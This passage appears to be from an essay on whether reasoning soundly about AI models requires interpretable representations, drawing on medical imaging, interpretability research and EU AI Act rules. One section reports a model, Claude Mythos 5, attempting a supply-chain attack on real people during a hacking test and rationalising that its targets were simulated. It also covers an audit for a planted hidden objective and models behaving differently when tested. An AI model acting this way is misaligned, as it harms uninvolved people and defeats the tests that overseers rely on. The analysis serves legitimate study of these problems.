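It is also hard to decide which track record to rely on. Suppose a model is right for 95% of all patients, but for 97.8% of those X-rayed on a fixed machine and only 70% of the remaining tenth, who were X-rayed on a portable one. A doctor using the portable machine should rely on the 70% figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because any single case belongs to many groups and reliability differs between them. Finding the groups that matter takes some idea of what the model responds to, which could come from readable representations or from a breakdown of errors by machine.

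London's analogy also has limits. Lithium doesn't change from year to year, but a developer may replace a model within months. Lithium also works the same way inside and outside a trial, whereas a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. His argument is strong for a fixed diagnostic classifier but weaker for a general-purpose agent.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam object to explanations on other grounds in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that a doctor who sees a heatmap has to guess what mattered about the highlighted region, and will tend to assume the model saw what a doctor would have looked for, so the heatmap reassures the doctor without explaining the model's output. They recommend thorough validation in many settings instead, but still consider explanations useful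 for debugging and auditing. The *Fool Me Once?* study later found a similar problem with written explanations.

Rudin could accept nearly all of this, since the criticism is of after-the-fact explanation. But she would replace the black box, while Ghassemi's group would test it more thoroughly.

### Knowing the process without reading the concepts

Step 5 assumes that knowing a process requires being able to name its parts. But people who have a network's weights can sometimes prove things about it without naming its parts. Suppose they can show that a model's score never changes more than twice as fast as its input, and the score for one X-ray is 0.5 above the threshold for an effusion. Then no change to the input smaller than 0.25 can reverse the diagnosis, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The proof covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested. However, such proofs usually cover only small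 changes, and using a different X-ray machine changes an image by much more.

Interpretations are also less secure than step 5 suggests, because the names people give to atoms, and the edits used to check those names, also rely on finite tests. The problem in steps 1 to 3 therefore applies to reading representations too. Reading them is still valuable because it adds a second kind of evidence, whose errors probably differ from those of behavioural tests.

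Several interpretability researchers now defend something like this more modest view. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Later that year, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks specific safety problems, uses the simplest method that works, and measures progress on tasks with checkable results.

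Amodei is more ambitious and wants interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he too writes that it is "not an all-or-nothing matter". If partial understanding supports partial conclusions, then interpretable representations help people reason soundly about a model but aren't required, and how much they help depends on what someone wants to know.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

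The second hospital can most easily find out whether the model will work there by testing it on a few hundred of its own X-rays. If the hospital has used portable machines for everyone, the test will reveal the fault immediately. The first hospital can also tell the two models in the example apart by X-raying a few healthy patients on the portable machine. But someone has to think of that experiment, and readable representations have helped researchers come up with such experiments in practice. For example, the piggy-bank neuron in CLIP led researchers to try pasting dollar signs onto photographs.

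The claim is most plausible for conditions that nobody can test in advance. A developer cannot give a model real control of a power grid to see what it does, and the model may be able to distinguish a simulated grid from a real one. Some knowledge of the model's internal process may then be the best evidence available. That knowledge must still be weighed against other evidence, and studies in which people predict a model's outputs have not shown that explanations reliably improve the predictions.

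### Finding the cause of an error

"Cause" can mean a feature of the input, a fault in the training data or a step in the computation. Finding the first kind doesn't require access to the model's internals. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) located a planted hospital marker from changes in the inputs and outputs alone, and a hospital could respond by cropping the corner of every image to remove it.

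An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a harder case. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by rerunning the situation in simulation and studying the model's reasoning. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this.

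Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. This behavioural evidence considerably weakens the natural explanation that the attacks were honest mistakes, but it doesn't show what did cause them. The model's stated reasons could be rationalizations, or it might draw on different information when it acts than when it answers a question. Tests on hidden states could help to distinguish these possibilities, so the claim that sound reasoning about a model requires interpretable representations has its best support here, though only for one kind of cause.

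An exercise at Anthropic suggests the same. One team planted a flaw in a model and four others had to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the company's paper on the exercise, reports that three of the four succeeded, and Amodei says interpretability tools helped some of them. The team that failed could only query the model, but it also had no access to the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that reading representations made the difference.

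### Justifying a decision to the person affected

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants from a CV and a video interview. One applicant scores 0.44, below the 0.50 she needs, and wants to know whether the decision was fair and what she could change. She can't learn either from being told that her video weakly activated atom 3,107, even if the atom's name is accurate.

The employer could instead change the inputs and run the model again. The score might rise to 0.51 if the CV showed two more years of experience, and to 0.58 if another person read the same answers in the video. Both results are facts about the model that the applicant can use. But the employer could truthfully report only the first and conceal that her appearance or voice had counted against her. An auditor who can run the model would be a better safeguard against this than a dictionary of its hidden features.

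### Are input-changing methods a counterexample?

Input replacement and EMAP refute the strong version of the claim that sound reasoning about a model requires interpretable representations. If replacing the video changes the score, then the score depended on the video in that case, whatever the hidden vectors mean. EMAP gives a provable result about a whole test set. Rudin's criticism of models that imitate the original doesn't apply to replacing the video, because the evidence comes from running the original model.

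Defenders of the claim can correctly object that these methods describe only the inputs that somebody tried, and that their scores depend on what replaces the missing modality. But the first objection applies equally to edits of hidden states, and the second is a reason to state the replacement, which narrows the conclusion but doesn't make it unsound. Defenders are still right that input changes alone often can't show how a model computes its answer, though many decisions don't depend on knowing that.

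### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They need to include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable".

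Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, such as the employer in the example, must provide them. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this applies to decisions in which a human took part as well as fully automated ones.

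Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of these rules:

| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

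Article 86 still takes effect on the Act's general starting date, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives as 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

The right in Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. It applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the new rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could leave few people able to rely on the right before December 2027. Deployers are also supposed to get the information they need from the provider's Article 13 instructions, which providers don't have to supply until then.

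A patient with a wrong X-ray diagnosis would usually have no right under Article 86 at any date, because diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk through the medical device rules in Annex I. Article 86 does cover emergency triage systems, which are in Annex III.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires interpretable representations. Article 13 is about interpreting a system's output, and a deployer could meet Article 86 by describing how it used the system's score and which facts decided the case. The technical meaning of "sufficiently transparent" is still unsettled. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management.

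The closest court guidance concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). It held that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by changing the inputs.
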